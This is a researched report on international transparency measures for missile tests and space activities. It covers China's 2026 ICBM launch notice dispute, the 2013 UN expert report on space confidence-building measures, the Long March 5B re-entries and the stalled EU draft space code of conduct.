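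*Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), an editorial in the state-run tabloid Global Times, put the case more sharply, pointing out that the signatories make up barely a fifth of the UN's members and that most neither test ballistic missiles nor are near China's launches. It argued that no universal standard for notices exists, because the strict American rules are mainly a bilateral arrangement with Russia. It added that a vaguely announced American Trident test off southern California had caused public alarm in 2015.

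The editorial is right that the 24-hour rule is not universal, but its example from 2015 is weaker. The lack of a clear public warning frightened people then, whereas the July complaint concerned messages between governments. The United States had been sending such messages to other members of the Code since 2010.

### The case against a standing duty

China's best argument against advance notice is that it helps other countries collect data on its missiles. A test flight is a rare chance to measure a rival's missile, but radars and radio receivers can record its track and telemetry only when they are within sight of some part of the flight. In *Запускаю без предупреждения* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted two specialists at the Moscow institute IMEMO. Alexei Arbatov said the United States wants as much technical data as it can get on Chinese ICBMs before China deploys them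 in large numbers. Alexander Yermakov said notices would let the Americans plan the flights of their electronic reconnaissance aircraft, as they already do for Russian tests.

The July 2026 landing area is about 4,000 km from Guam, where the United States has a large air base. A jet flying at 800 km an hour would take five hours to reach the landing area, so two hours' notice is too short for it to arrive in time, while 24 hours is ample. A deliberately short notice thus gives radar crews time to prepare while keeping some of the best intelligence collectors away. No Chinese official has given this as the reason for the two-hour notice, but the Global Times editorial mentions analysts who see the longer notice period as a way to probe China's nuclear secrets.

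But part of that secrecy is already gone. China has to close areas of sea and air to traffic before a test, and Alberque and colleagues found that it regularly issues NOTAMs for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and space launches. Before the July test, a maritime intelligence company published images of two Chinese satellite-tracking ships in the Pacific. An American planner could have sent an aircraft on that evidence. A private notice would still help the planner by confirming the day and ruling out other explanations, such as a naval exercise, so China would lose some secrecy by giving one, but less than Arbatov and Yermakov imply.

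China's second argument is that its arsenal is small. It has more than 600 warheads, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A state with a small arsenal depends more on its rivals' uncertainty about how well its missiles work. It also tests at long range less often, so a rival learns more from watching each flight. This is a strong argument against sharing telemetry, as START I required, but a much weaker one against sending a four-item message that a satellite would confirm a minute after launch. India, France and Britain have smaller arsenals than China and belong to the Code, although none of them has to worry as much about American reconnaissance.

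The third argument is that all states should negotiate any rule meant to apply to all of them, which in practice means negotiating at the UN. The members of an export-control group that China does not belong to drafted the Hague Code, and the 41 governments presented it in Geneva as a finished text. This is a fair objection to calling the Code a universal standard, but the General Assembly has repeatedly endorsed it, and reports of Li's speech don't mention him proposing an alternative text. Kommersant describes China as insisting on its right to decide how open to be, and in what form, according to its own interests. A binding UN rule would take away that right, just as an agreement with Washington would.

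Alberque and colleagues suggest motives that China is less likely to state. Regular notices would draw attention to how many missiles it tests, and Beijing worries that reducing the risk of an accident would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. They also note that China has little to gain in return, because American tests in the Pacific do not threaten its territory.

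### What China already accepts

Since 2009 China has had to give Russia at least 24 hours' notice of the missile launches their agreement covers, so its forces can evidently plan tests around such a rule. The agreement does not refute the argument about sensors, however. Russia is a partner, and it defended the July test as China's "sovereign right". The agreement also keeps notices confidential, and China does not have to notify Russia of launches to the south-east, the direction of both Pacific flights.

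The Russian agreement suggests a compromise, because it lets each side leave a few launches unannounced. A similar allowance in an American–Chinese agreement would let China leave the first flights of its newest missile unannounced while announcing routine launches. But even two exemptions a year could cover every long-range test China has recently made over the Pacific.

### One notice or a rule

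An ad hoc notice that arrives in time does much of what a rule would do for a single launch. It needs no treaty, so China can give one without accepting terms it dislikes. When the United States proposed an agreement modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, China objected that such a text implied a hostility between the two countries that did not exist. A notice given as a courtesy does not imply hostility. China can also choose to send one during a dispute like that of 2024, when it halted talks on nuclear arms over American arms sales to Taiwan.

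Because China's notices are ad hoc, an American crew learns nothing from a missing one. It can infer something from a missing Russian notice, because the 1988 agreement requires one for every launch. Suppose China fired ten missiles into the Pacific over some years and announced six. A crew that then saw an unannounced launch would know that four harmless launches had also come without notice. If China had announced all ten, an unannounced launch would be unusual.

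A standing rule carries a risk, because a missing notice becomes more alarming as notices become more reliable, even if the omission was an accident. Such a rule therefore needs a dependable channel staffed at both ends, which Washington and Beijing would have to build first.

A rule would also prevent disputes like the one in July and August. China called its notice generous and the United States called it irresponsible, and they had no agreed minimum to settle the matter. Within two days, a message meant to reassure had become a grievance. The sender of an ad hoc notice also chooses who receives it, and so far the recipients have mostly been governments with some influence in the Pacific. A rule covering "affected states", once that term was defined, would also reach the Philippines and Tuvalu.

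Alberque and colleagues hoped that China's 2024 notice and its regular NOTAMs might lead to a formal agreement. The 2026 test gives little support to that hope, because China notified about as many governments as before and its ambassador then denied that the practice created any duty.

### Talks since August

Neither side has changed its position on notices. In September, after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the White House said President Trump had called for three-way arms control talks with China and Russia, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timeline, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev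 nuclear pledge*. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three, Kang reports.

Accounts differ on whether China has softened its position on arms control. Kang writes that it still expects the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals substantially before it accepts limits. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's published remarks left out the related demand that they do so before China will engage in arms control at all. Launch notices do not limit weapons, so China could discuss them without giving up either position. A non-binding 2014 memorandum between the US and Chinese defence ministries already provides for voluntary exchanges about major military activities, and the two could add missile launches to it. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, proposed a wider notice regime that would begin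 with the five recognised nuclear powers. The proposal produced no result, which Kommersant attributes to bad relations among the five.

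## The 2013 UN expert report on transparency in space

In July 2013 experts from fifteen countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on a list of voluntary ways for states to tell one another what they are doing in space. The list covers launch notices, satellites that change course, rocket stages that fall out of orbit, military budgets and visits to launch sites. The text on launch notices cites the Hague Code as an example to follow, and the Chinese expert accepted it even though China has never joined the Code.

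### Fifteen experts, fifteen days

General Assembly resolution 65/68 asked the Secretary-General to set up a group to study transparency and confidence-building measures (TCBMs) in space. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2013) lists one expert from each of the five permanent members of the Security Council and one each from Brazil, Chile, Italy, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Romania, South Africa, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Ukraine. The group included diplomats, engineers and lawyers, and the Romanian expert, Dumitru-Dorin Prunariu, had flown in space. India and Japan, which launch their own satellites, had no expert in the group.

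Victor Vasiliev, deputy head of Russia's mission in Geneva, chaired the expert group's three five-day sessions, held in New York in July 2012, Geneva in April 2013 and New York in July 2013. Between sessions he consulted other UN bodies and briefed governments that had no seat in the group.

The experts reached consensus largely by asking for little that was new. Vasiliev (2015) recalled in *TCBMs*, a speech to a UN conference, that they did not want to "reinvent the wheel" and looked for proposals that would not undermine any state's security. Before the second session, he said that most of the experts wanted voluntary measures, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The experts also softened the text by asking states to act "to the greatest extent practicable" and in line with their national interests, which allows a government to do nothing. They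 took note of two rival proposals, a draft treaty from China and Russia and a draft code of conduct from the European Union, without choosing between them.

The General Assembly then approved the report by consensus, the first on this subject in decades, according to Vasiliev. Meyer (2018), in *Do TCBMs have a Future?*, thought it remarkable that the group had agreed on anything of substance and that all its members were men.

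### What states already had to report

The experts could build on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to warn others of dangers to astronauts and to consult before an activity that could seriously interfere with someone else's. They also had the United Nations' *Study on the application of confidence-building measures in outer space* (1993), which an earlier group had helped prepare when few countries could operate satellites. By 2013, more than 60 states and other bodies owned or operated them.

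The closest thing to a notice rule was the Registration Convention of 1975. A state that puts an object into orbit must enter it in a national register and send the UN five facts: the launching state, a registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. Wilton Park's *Transparency and confidence building measures* (2025), a report of a meeting of practitioners, notes that states outside the Convention can register objects under a 1961 General Assembly resolution.

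Registration serves a different purpose from a launch notice. It tells other states whose object is in orbit, which matters if the object later does damage and someone has to pay. The information is due only "as soon as practicable" after launch, with no fixed deadline, and often arrives months later, so it does not help radar crews tracking a rocket's ascent.

The UN's space office counts more than 90 per cent of satellites and other spacecraft as registered, but Porras (2019) found in *Shared risks*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, that many entries give only a vague function, such as "remote sensing", and regularly leave out the orbit. The Convention also does not require a state to report when a satellite later moves. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, keeps its own filings, but these do not supply the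 missing information, because military satellites may change frequency when they need to and satellites that communicate by laser fall outside its remit.

### The recommended measures

The 2013 measures range from publishing a policy paper to warning others before destroying a satellite. The experts did not state how outsiders could check each measure, so the last column of this table gives this report's own assessment.

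| Measure | Whom to tell | When | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space policies and strategies | Everyone, by publication | No date given | By comparing them with what the state does |
| Military space spending | The UN, through existing spending reports | Yearly | Hardly at all |
| Orbits and possible collisions | Affected governments and private operators | No deadline | With their own tracking |
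| Space launches and their missions | Not stated | Before launch | Satellites detect the launch but not its mission |
| Risky manoeuvres | States whose satellites may be in danger | "In a timely manner" | With their own tracking |
| High-risk re-entries | States that may be affected, the Secretary-General, international bodies | "In a timely manner" | With their own tracking |
| Deliberate break-ups | States that may be affected | Before the event | By tracking the debris |
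| Visits to launch sites and control centres | Guests the host invites | When the host chooses | By going |

The exchange of space policies is meant to let governments compare an unusual manoeuvre with the published aims of the country responsible. Porras gives the example of France, whose policy names four priorities. Most French activities fit these priorities, so other countries can be fairly confident about what a French satellite is doing. However, these policies tend to be general, and some states developing anti-satellite weapons publish none.

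The experts asked governments to report their spending through an existing UN system. In the 2023 cycle, 63 states submitted military spending reports, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. That was about a third of the UN's members and a 50 per cent rise in a year. The reports cover all military spending, not only spending on space.

Unlike the Hague Code's notice, the report's launch notice should state the rocket's mission, but it is otherwise vaguer, with no list of contents and no named recipient. The report sets no lead time in hours or days for any of its notices. The clause on break-ups is the only one that discourages the activity itself as well as calling for notice of it. Under this clause, states should avoid deliberately destroying anything in orbit if this would create long-lasting debris. If they consider it necessary, they should do it low enough for the pieces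 to fall soon.

The experts suggested that states use the consultation procedures in the Outer Space Treaty and the rules of the International Telecommunication Union to clear up ambiguous situations. They also wanted each state, international organisation and private company with a space programme to name a contact point. Without one, a government worried by an approaching satellite may not know whom to call.

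### The experts' own tests

The most reusable part of the report is a short set of criteria for a good measure. The measure should be "clear, practical and proven", where "proven" means that at least one state or other body has already shown that it works. Other parties should be able to confirm, alone or together, that a state has carried it out. It should also reduce the causes of mistrust, misunderstanding and miscalculation.

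The experts turned these criteria into five questions (who, what, why, when and how) and asked each one about both carrying out the measure and demonstrating it. These questions are easy to answer for a launch notice under the 1988 US–Soviet agreement. The launching country sends the notice at least a day ahead, and the other country can use its satellites to see whether a launch followed.

Published policies are harder to confirm. Anyone can check that a government has issued a policy, but not that it means what it wrote. Spending figures are harder still, because an outsider would need to see the accounts. The report does not include results from applying its tests to its own measures, and several of them would have had difficulty passing the confirmation test.

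Requiring proof also has a drawback, because some state has to try a measure first, alone or with a partner, before a larger group can recommend it. Launch notices had been in use for decades by 2013.

### The Long March 5B stages

Four launches of China's Long March 5B between 2020 and 2022 were a hard test of the measures. Most rockets drop their first stage minutes after launch, over an area that the launching country can clear beforehand. The Long March 5B has only a core stage and four side boosters, so the core goes into orbit with the cargo. Each core was about 30 metres long and 20 tonnes in weight, and could not restart its engines to control its descent. Drag from the upper air brought each one down within days, at an unplanned location.

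| Launch | Cargo | Fell | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2020 | Test spacecraft | 11 May | Atlantic, off West Africa; villagers in Côte d'Ivoire found metal debris |
| 29 April 2021 | First module of China's space station | 9 May | Indian Ocean, near the Maldives |
| 24 July 2022 | Second module | 30 July | South-East Asia; debris turned up in Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 31 October 2022 | Third module | 4 November | Pacific, after Spain had closed part of its airspace |

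By a common rule of thumb, 20 to 40 per cent of a large object survives re-entry, or four to eight tonnes for one of these stages. Each stage passed over every latitude between about 41 degrees north and 41 degrees south, where most of the world's people live.

China did not hide the launches. In May 2021 a foreign ministry spokesman called the chance of harm from a falling stage extremely low, and after the stage came down, another spokesman said that China had shared its forecasts through international channels. In July 2022 Bill Nelson, the head of NASA, complained that China "did not share specific trajectory information". China's claim and Nelson's complaint may both be true, because a forecast of when a stage will fall is less useful to other trackers than the detailed path data they need to make their own forecasts.

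The US military tracked the stages and published their positions, and the European Union's tracking network and private analysts issued forecasts. But none of them could tell which parts China's engineers expected to survive, or whether any fuel remained on board.

The experts' ten questions, applied to a warning about one of these stages, show where the gaps were:

| Question | Carrying out the measure | Confirming it |
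|---|---|---|
| Who? | China, which launched the rocket | Anyone who tracks objects in orbit |
| What? | A warning with the forecast time, the path and the parts likely to survive | The warning, compared with the tracked path |
| Why? | To let states close airspace and judge the danger | To show whether China's forecasts deserve trust |
| When? | From launch, with updates until the stage falls | After the fall |
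| How? | No agreed form or channel | Tracking shows the fall, but no public record shows who received a warning |

The recommendation on re-entries is also easy to avoid, because it covers only "high-risk" events and sets no threshold for that term. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, put the chance that the July 2022 stage would injure someone at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 230, which is 10 to 43 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that several space agencies use. But the risk to any one person was less than one in a trillion, so a spokesman could accurately call that risk extremely low.

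A separate clause on emergencies covers a loss of control that makes a dangerous re-entry more likely. It applies to accidents like the one in March 2021, when an American Falcon 9 upper stage failed to make its planned descent and broke up over the north-western United States. The clause does not apply well to China's Long March 5B stages, because they behaved as their designers expected.

Even a perfect notice would have been of limited help. Re-entry forecasts are typically wrong by up to a fifth of the time remaining, because the density of the upper air varies and the drag on a stage changes as it tumbles. That is nearly five hours either way a day ahead, or about three orbits, and 12 minutes an hour ahead, in which the stage covers more than 5,000 km. In November 2022 Spain closed part of its airspace for about 40 minutes because of a falling stage, delaying some 300 flights, and the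 stage fell into the Pacific. A state that announces a missile test knows where and when it will launch, but the sender of a notice about an uncontrolled stage knows neither the time nor the place of re-entry precisely. The real remedy is a rocket that can steer itself down.

### What states have done since

The General Assembly sent the report to three bodies: the Conference on Disarmament, the Disarmament Commission and the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The UN Disarmament Commission's *Secretariat non-paper* (2018), a background note for delegates, describes the follow-up. The Conference on Disarmament discussed the measures informally every year from 2014 to 2017. The space committee agreed on 12 safety guidelines in 2016, some of which overlap with the experts' measures, and its working group added nine in early 2018. Two committees of the General Assembly held the joint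 meeting that the experts had suggested.

Most of this activity took place inside the UN. The UN Secretary-General's 2017 report, *Transparency and confidence-building measures in outer space activities*, reviewed how UN offices could help states carry out the measures. A year later, the background note still included a question for delegates about how a UN office might collect and pass on launch notices.

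Porras concluded in 2019 that states had done little to give the measures practical effect. In an undated presentation, Porras also described implementation as relatively low, judging by what states had reported to the Secretary-General. Russia paid for UNIDIR's space security work in 2018, but the finding reflects poorly on a process that a Russian chaired. The finding rests on states' own reports, though, and a government may follow a measure without reporting it.

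He tried to make the measures specific enough to use. The UN's space office could receive notices of satellite manoeuvres and forward them to national contact points. States that test anti-satellite weapons could follow three rules: create no debris; if that is impossible, test low enough for the debris to fall soon; and tell others beforehand. States without such weapons could put pressure on the rest by buying space services only from countries and companies that follow the measures. He expected armed forces to resist announcing secret missions, but argued that better tracking would reveal their manoeuvres anyway.

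India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites since the report. India did so in March 2019 at an altitude of about 300 km, low enough for most of the debris to fall within weeks. But Russia did so in November 2021 at nearly 500 km, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station took shelter. The Pentagon said it had received no advance notice, though the UN group, which had a Russian chairman, had recommended giving it.

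Since 2022 several states have pledged not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, as the UN General Assembly noted in resolution 78/52. These pledges go further than the 2013 report, which only calls on states to avoid creating long-lasting debris. Outsiders can also check whether states keep them, because a destructive test leaves fragments that many countries can track.

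The UN Disarmament Commission worked on transparency in space in 2018, 2022 and 2023, and agreed on recommendations by consensus on 20 April 2023. According to UNODA, these were its first recommendations on any subject since 2017. The four-page annex to the *Report of the Disarmament Commission for 2023* (2023) contains 12 voluntary measures. Under these, states should hold regular talks on space policy, share tracking data as far as practicable and supervise their private companies more closely. They should also consider naming contact points to help with notices of risky manoeuvres.

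That last item is weaker than the 2013 version. The experts wrote in 2013 that states should notify others of such manoeuvres and establish contact points. Ten years later, the Commission asked states only to consider establishing contact points, and made all 12 measures subject to national security. The Commission includes every UN member, while the expert group had fifteen members, so some weakening was likely, and the wider agreement has some value. But the new text doesn't specify when, in what form or to whom a government should send a notice.

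At the Wilton Park meeting in January 2025, practitioners observed that space transparency and confidence-building measures had no dedicated platform. They cited the Hague Code as a model because it has a platform for its own notices. They also warned that a notice from one state to another does not always lead to a conversation, and that publishing a military doctrine without explanation can look like a threat.

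In June 2026, Peter Martinez, South Africa's expert in the 2013 group, repeated its three criteria in his *Statement to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (Martinez, 2026). He then listed measures that states might adopt in future. They include notices of launches and manoeuvres, which the group had recommended in 2013, and timely registration of satellites, including military ones, which the Registration Convention has required of its members since 1976.

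### Instead of a treaty, or before one?

China and Russia have long wanted a treaty against weapons in space, and many other states share that aim. In the 2023 talks, as UNODA describes them, these governments insisted on a legally binding text, while the United States, Britain and other Western states wanted political agreements soon. To supporters of a treaty, voluntary measures look like a diversion, because they take up diplomats' time and let governments claim progress without limiting any weapons. A state could develop an anti-satellite missile, publish a policy that says so, announce each test and still comply with nearly everything the experts recommended.

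The experts wrote that transparency and confidence-building measures (TCBMs) can complement arms control measures but not replace them, and that voluntary steps can form a basis for binding ones. Martinez argues that Cold War TCBMs helped create the conditions for later treaties, and that a practice many states follow consistently can become an international norm and then a law.

The 1988 launch agreement is some evidence that a smaller step need not weaken the will to finish a larger treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it before START and still completed START three years later. But the voluntary steps of 2013 are a looser commitment than the 1988 agreement, and the START talks were already well under way in 1988.

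Voluntary measures could not have displaced treaty negotiations on space, because none were under way. China and Russia presented their draft treaty in 2008 to the Conference on Disarmament, which had failed for years to agree on a programme of work. The American government objected that nobody could verify the treaty. The draft may even have relied too heavily on voluntary measures. Vasiliev described transparency and confidence-building measures (TCBMs) as a possible temporary measure while the proposed treaty had no verification system, which fits poorly with his own group's view that they cannot substitute for verification.

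Linking the voluntary measures to the Chinese–Russian treaty has also lost them some support. In 2018 the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on transparency and confidence-building measures in space, which had passed without a vote in each of the previous five years. Porras reports that the United States still supported the measures but objected to the link with the treaty. The resolution passed by 176 votes to two, with two abstentions.

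The argument that voluntary measures have crowded out a treaty is weak, and there is little evidence so far that they will lead to one. Norms develop from what states do, and most states have done little. The measures most likely to help are those that others can check. If states announced their satellites' manoeuvres and trackers compared the notices with what they observed, a few years of records would show how much of a treaty outsiders could verify. Washington rejected the draft treaty over verification. The satellites that matter most to such a treaty are military, and Porras expects armed forces to be the most reluctant to send notices.

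## The EU's draft code of conduct for space and why it stalled

In 2013, UN experts endorsed a multilateral code of conduct as one way to encourage responsible behaviour in space, and the European Union was already drafting one. The draft included many of the measures in the experts' report, as well as a central office to receive notices and pass them on, which the report lacked. Delegations from 109 states met in New York in July 2015 to negotiate the code, but several objected to negotiating there, and the meeting became a discussion instead. No government has revived the draft since.

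### The drafts, 2007 to 2014

In December 2006 the UN General Assembly asked governments for concrete proposals on transparency and confidence-building measures in space. A month later China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The EU proposed a code in its reply to the Assembly in September 2007. According to *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/203* (Council of the European Union, 2015), EU governments approved a first draft in December 2008 and a revised one in September 2010. Meyer suggests in *The Diplomacy of Space Security* (2014) that the Chinese test and the American destruction of a satellite in February 2008 help explain the first draft.

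The EU planned to finish the code outside the United Nations. Marchisio's *Draft Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, a 2010 account by the Italian professor who later chaired the New York meeting, described the draft as a "self-sustained initiative" on which UN bodies would only be kept informed. If enough countries showed interest, a special conference could open the code for them to join, as one had for the Hague Code.

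In June 2012 the EU presented a new version of the draft code in Vienna to 110 participants from more than 40 countries. *EU launches negotiations on an International Code of Conduct* announced that talks on the text would start that October. Instead, the EU held three rounds of open consultations, in Kyiv and Bangkok in 2013 and in Luxembourg in May 2014. More than 60 states attended each round. The EU also paid for regional seminars in Kuala Lumpur, Addis Ababa, Mexico City and Astana.

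The March 2014 draft, discussed in Luxembourg, made several concessions. *The International Code of Conduct*, an American critic's comparison of the last two published drafts in The Space Review, lists a new line on the importance of preventing an arms race in space and an assurance that the code would not prejudice work in UN bodies. But Jacek Bylica, the EU envoy who chaired the meeting, admitted that the draft "does not meet the concerns and expectations of all", according to Farnsworth's *Fate of Space Code Remains Unclear*. Many participants still wanted to start negotiating. In February 2015 the EU set aside about €1.3 million for further outreach and up to three multilateral meetings.

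### What the 2014 draft required

The European Union's *Draft International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2014) was voluntary and not legally binding. Its central rule was that subscribing states would refrain from any action that directly or indirectly damaged or destroyed a space object. It allowed exceptions for imperative safety reasons, especially a danger to human life; for reducing debris; and for actions justified under the UN Charter, including self-defence. A state relying on an exception still had to create as little debris as practicable.

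The United States said it shot down its failing satellite in 2008 because the toxic fuel on board could hurt people, which would have fitted the rule's safety exception. China's 2007 test would have fitted none of the three exceptions. India's 2019 test left little long-lived debris, but it would still have broken the rule, because testing a weapon is not among the exceptions. A government could claim that it needed a test for self-defence, though the wording better fits a response to an actual attack. The draft did not prohibit states from building anti-satellite weapons or putting weapons in orbit.

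The other parts concerned information and talks.

| Part | What subscribing states would do | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | Tell potentially affected states about risky manoeuvres, likely collisions, launches, break-ups, dangerous re-entries and loss of control | "In a timely manner" | Only "to the greatest extent practicable" |
| Policy statements | Share space strategies, including security policy, main programmes and accident-prevention procedures | Yearly | Only "where available and appropriate" |
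| Visits | Invite others to launch sites, control centres and launches | When the host chooses | Voluntary |
| Consultation | Hold talks when a state believes that another's activity may break the code and affect it directly | Soon enough to reduce the danger | No penalty if talks fail |
| Annual meeting | Review the code and consider changes | Yearly | Consensus; changes need written consent from every subscribing state |
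| Central contact point | Choose an office to pass on notices, keep a database and act as secretariat | At the first annual meeting | Database reserved for subscribing states |

If one subscribing state planned to fly an inspection satellite close to another's communications satellite, it would notify the contact point, naming the owner as potentially affected, and the contact point would forward the notice. If no notice came and the owner's trackers spotted the approach, the owner could request consultations through the database, and the two governments would have to talk before the danger passed. After a collision, the annual meeting could send experts to study what happened, but only if every government present agreed, including the one under suspicion. States would also choose what evidence to hand over.

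The draft's notice rule was vague even by the standards of the Hague Code. It did not list what a launch notice should contain, and it let the sender decide which states an event might affect. It was also weaker than the 2013 expert report on satellite break-ups. The experts wanted states to give notice before deliberately breaking up a satellite, but the EU's clause covered only break-ups "which have taken place". Notice after a break-up would help other states avoid the debris, but it could not show them beforehand that the missile they were about to detect was only a test.

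The institutions were the more original part of the draft code. Meyer (2017), in *Dark Forces Awaken*, praised the regular meetings, the structured exchange of information and the secretariat, none of which existed under the Outer Space Treaty. They would have given governments somewhere to raise concerns about each other's satellites.

### New York, July 2015

The meeting opened at UN headquarters on 27 July under the title "Multilateral Negotiations". The Space Review describes two procedural objections that changed the meeting's purpose. The EU had called it without a mandate from the General Assembly, so critics argued that it was not a UN event and could not negotiate a text under the UN's authority. Several delegations added that even with a mandate, countries could propose their own texts, which would have put the EU draft on the same footing as any rival.

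The chair then changed the work programme. *Chair's Summary* (Marchisio, 2015) records that participants discussed both substance and process "in a non-negotiating mode". According to the summary, they saw value in a voluntary code and thought it should leave out arms control issues already before UN disarmament bodies. They disagreed about self-defence and where to negotiate. Some favoured the Conference on Disarmament, despite its long deadlock and limited membership. Many suggested the UN space committee, which deals with civilian activities, and many others suggested the General Assembly. One view was that the Assembly had already given a sufficient mandate when it welcomed the 2013 report. Marchisio judged that a new mandate from the Assembly had the most support.

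Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the BRICS countries) had issued a joint statement on the opening day calling for consensus-based talks within the UN, with a clear mandate and no deadlines. Their leaders had made almost the same demand at a summit a year earlier, as Arms Control Today's *EU Ready for Negotiations on Space Code* reported.

The EU had planned to judge progress partly by whether the new meetings drew more than the 61 states it counted at the earlier consultations. The New York meeting drew 109 states, which showed interest in the subject, but many of them also wanted to change the process.

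The EU did not ask the Assembly for a mandate that autumn. In January 2016 Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, called the process "unsuccessful", according to Arms Control Today's *Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'* (2016). PSSI's *Global Assessment for 2016 Space Security Index* noted that the EU's global strategy of June 2016 still mentioned principles for responsible behaviour in space that might become a voluntary code. The EU has since archived its web page for the draft.

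### The objections and the replies

EU governments agreed on a complete text before they consulted the other space powers. Even the United States complained that the EU needed more input from countries such as Brazil and India, according to the Arms Control Association. By 2014 more than 80 states had taken part in the EU's consultations and the EU had changed the draft several times, but it still decided which changes to accept. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center and a supporter of the code, wrote in *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015) that the critics were "exactly right" on this point.

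The Hague Code also started with a small drafting group, but that group included the United States and Russia, the two largest missile powers, and the code gained 93 founding members. The EU lacked comparable influence in space in 2008 because it drafted its code without the United States, Russia, China, India or Japan. Those countries had little reason to accept a finished text covering their own satellites.

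**The talks had no UN mandate.** The EU and the United States had avoided the UN because they expected procedural disputes to delay the code there. Krepon pointed to the proposed treaty on material for nuclear weapons, which had been stuck in the Conference on Disarmament for almost two decades. The fear was reasonable, because consensus talks without a deadline would have let any government delay the code indefinitely. But the procedural dispute broke out anyway, on the first day in New York, after the EU had spent years on the text.

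Russia, China and some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected that the draft code named self-defence as a possible reason to destroy a satellite. They warned that this could open "a backdoor to the weaponization of space", in Krepon's paraphrase. Krepon replied that the right to self-defence is already in the UN Charter. He also argued that Washington and Moscow left each other's satellites alone throughout the Cold War partly because both insisted on that right and knew that a war in space would spread.

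Krepon's reply shows that the clause changed no one's legal rights. Deleting the exception would not have changed them either, because the draft was not binding and reaffirmed the Charter elsewhere. The dispute was about what a code should appear to approve. The EU could have removed the exception with little legal effect, though the United States might then have become harder to persuade.

**The code covered military activities.** According to SpaceNews, Russia, China, Ukraine, Mexico, Thailand, Brazil and Ethiopia wanted it to cover only peaceful uses, while the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and Italy wanted it to include military uses. After the Bangkok consultation, Bylica answered that rules on debris and collisions make sense only if they apply to every spacecraft. His argument is stronger, because debris from a military satellite is as dangerous to a civilian satellite as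 any other debris. A code limited to peaceful uses might also have left out the missile tests that helped prompt it.

**Newer space countries had little to gain.** Many participants in New York wanted the code to help them obtain knowledge and technology, and some feared that safety rules would make it harder for them to enter space. The 2014 draft encouraged cooperation but left each state free to decide how much to offer, so newer space countries would have accepted new duties with no guarantee of help.

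**Russia and China preferred a treaty.** In October 2015 Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, again called for talks on a binding agreement. Not all supporters of a treaty opposed the code. Algeria said the code could prepare the way for a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Divergent Paths Emerge in First Committee on Ways to Achieve Outer Space*. France replied that a treaty, unlike a code, would first have to define a space weapon. Yet Stewart also blamed the code's failure on disagreement over what counts as a space weapon or a peaceful use, so making the text voluntary had not avoided the problem.

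Russia, like the EU, was willing to accept voluntary rules that it had written itself. In 2014 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution that encouraged states to pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. The resolution passed with 126 votes in favour, four against and 46 abstentions. The EU objected that the pledge might encourage states to prepare weapons in case someone else broke it. The United States said that the pledge did not meet the 2013 experts' criteria for a good measure.

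**The United States also had doubts.** In January 2012 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton supported the EU's effort but said that the United States would not sign the 2010 draft. *More Limits on U.S. Space Systems Unacceptable*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the code would limit military options and so had to go to the Senate as a treaty. A critic in The Space Review added that the American military already warned other countries of possible collisions, and that other governments could later add burdensome duties to the code. Under the draft, however, no change could take effect without written consent from every subscribing state, so the United States could have blocked new duties if it had subscribed.

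The EU's concessions also drew criticism in Washington. The new line about an arms race was probably meant to reassure Moscow and Beijing, but it led the same critic to conclude that the code was a step towards arms control after all. Neither Russia nor China endorsed the draft in return.

### What survived elsewhere

Much of the draft code's civilian content reappeared in guidelines from the UN space committee. The committee's working group on the long-term sustainability of space activities began in 2010 under Peter Martinez. Four expert groups collected existing practice and proposed rules, and governments then added proposals. In June 2019 the committee, whose members include Russia, China, India and Brazil, adopted 21 voluntary guidelines by consensus, leaving seven other proposals unresolved. Under the guidelines, states should exchange contact details and data on objects in orbit,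 check for possible collisions during flight, and deal with the risks of uncontrolled re-entries. These measures resemble several of the notices the EU proposed. But the guidelines do not include the draft's ban on destroying satellites or its procedure for consultation over a suspected breach.

The five BRICS governments helped stop the EU's code in 2015. In September 2021 their leaders backed the committee's guidelines, according to TASS's *BRICS countries reaffirm commitment to preventing arms race in space*.

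The rule against destroying satellites later returned in a narrower form. On 18 April 2022, five months after Russia's anti-satellite test, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. More than 30 governments, including all EU members, have since made the same pledge. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, which called on all states to do so, by 155 votes to nine with nine abstentions. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States has made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

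The pledge is easier to apply than the EU's rule because it has no exceptions to argue over. It is also much narrower, since a state that makes it can still keep its missiles, use them in war, or test a weapon that attacks from orbit or with a laser. Russia and China have objected that it does not restrict existing arsenals.

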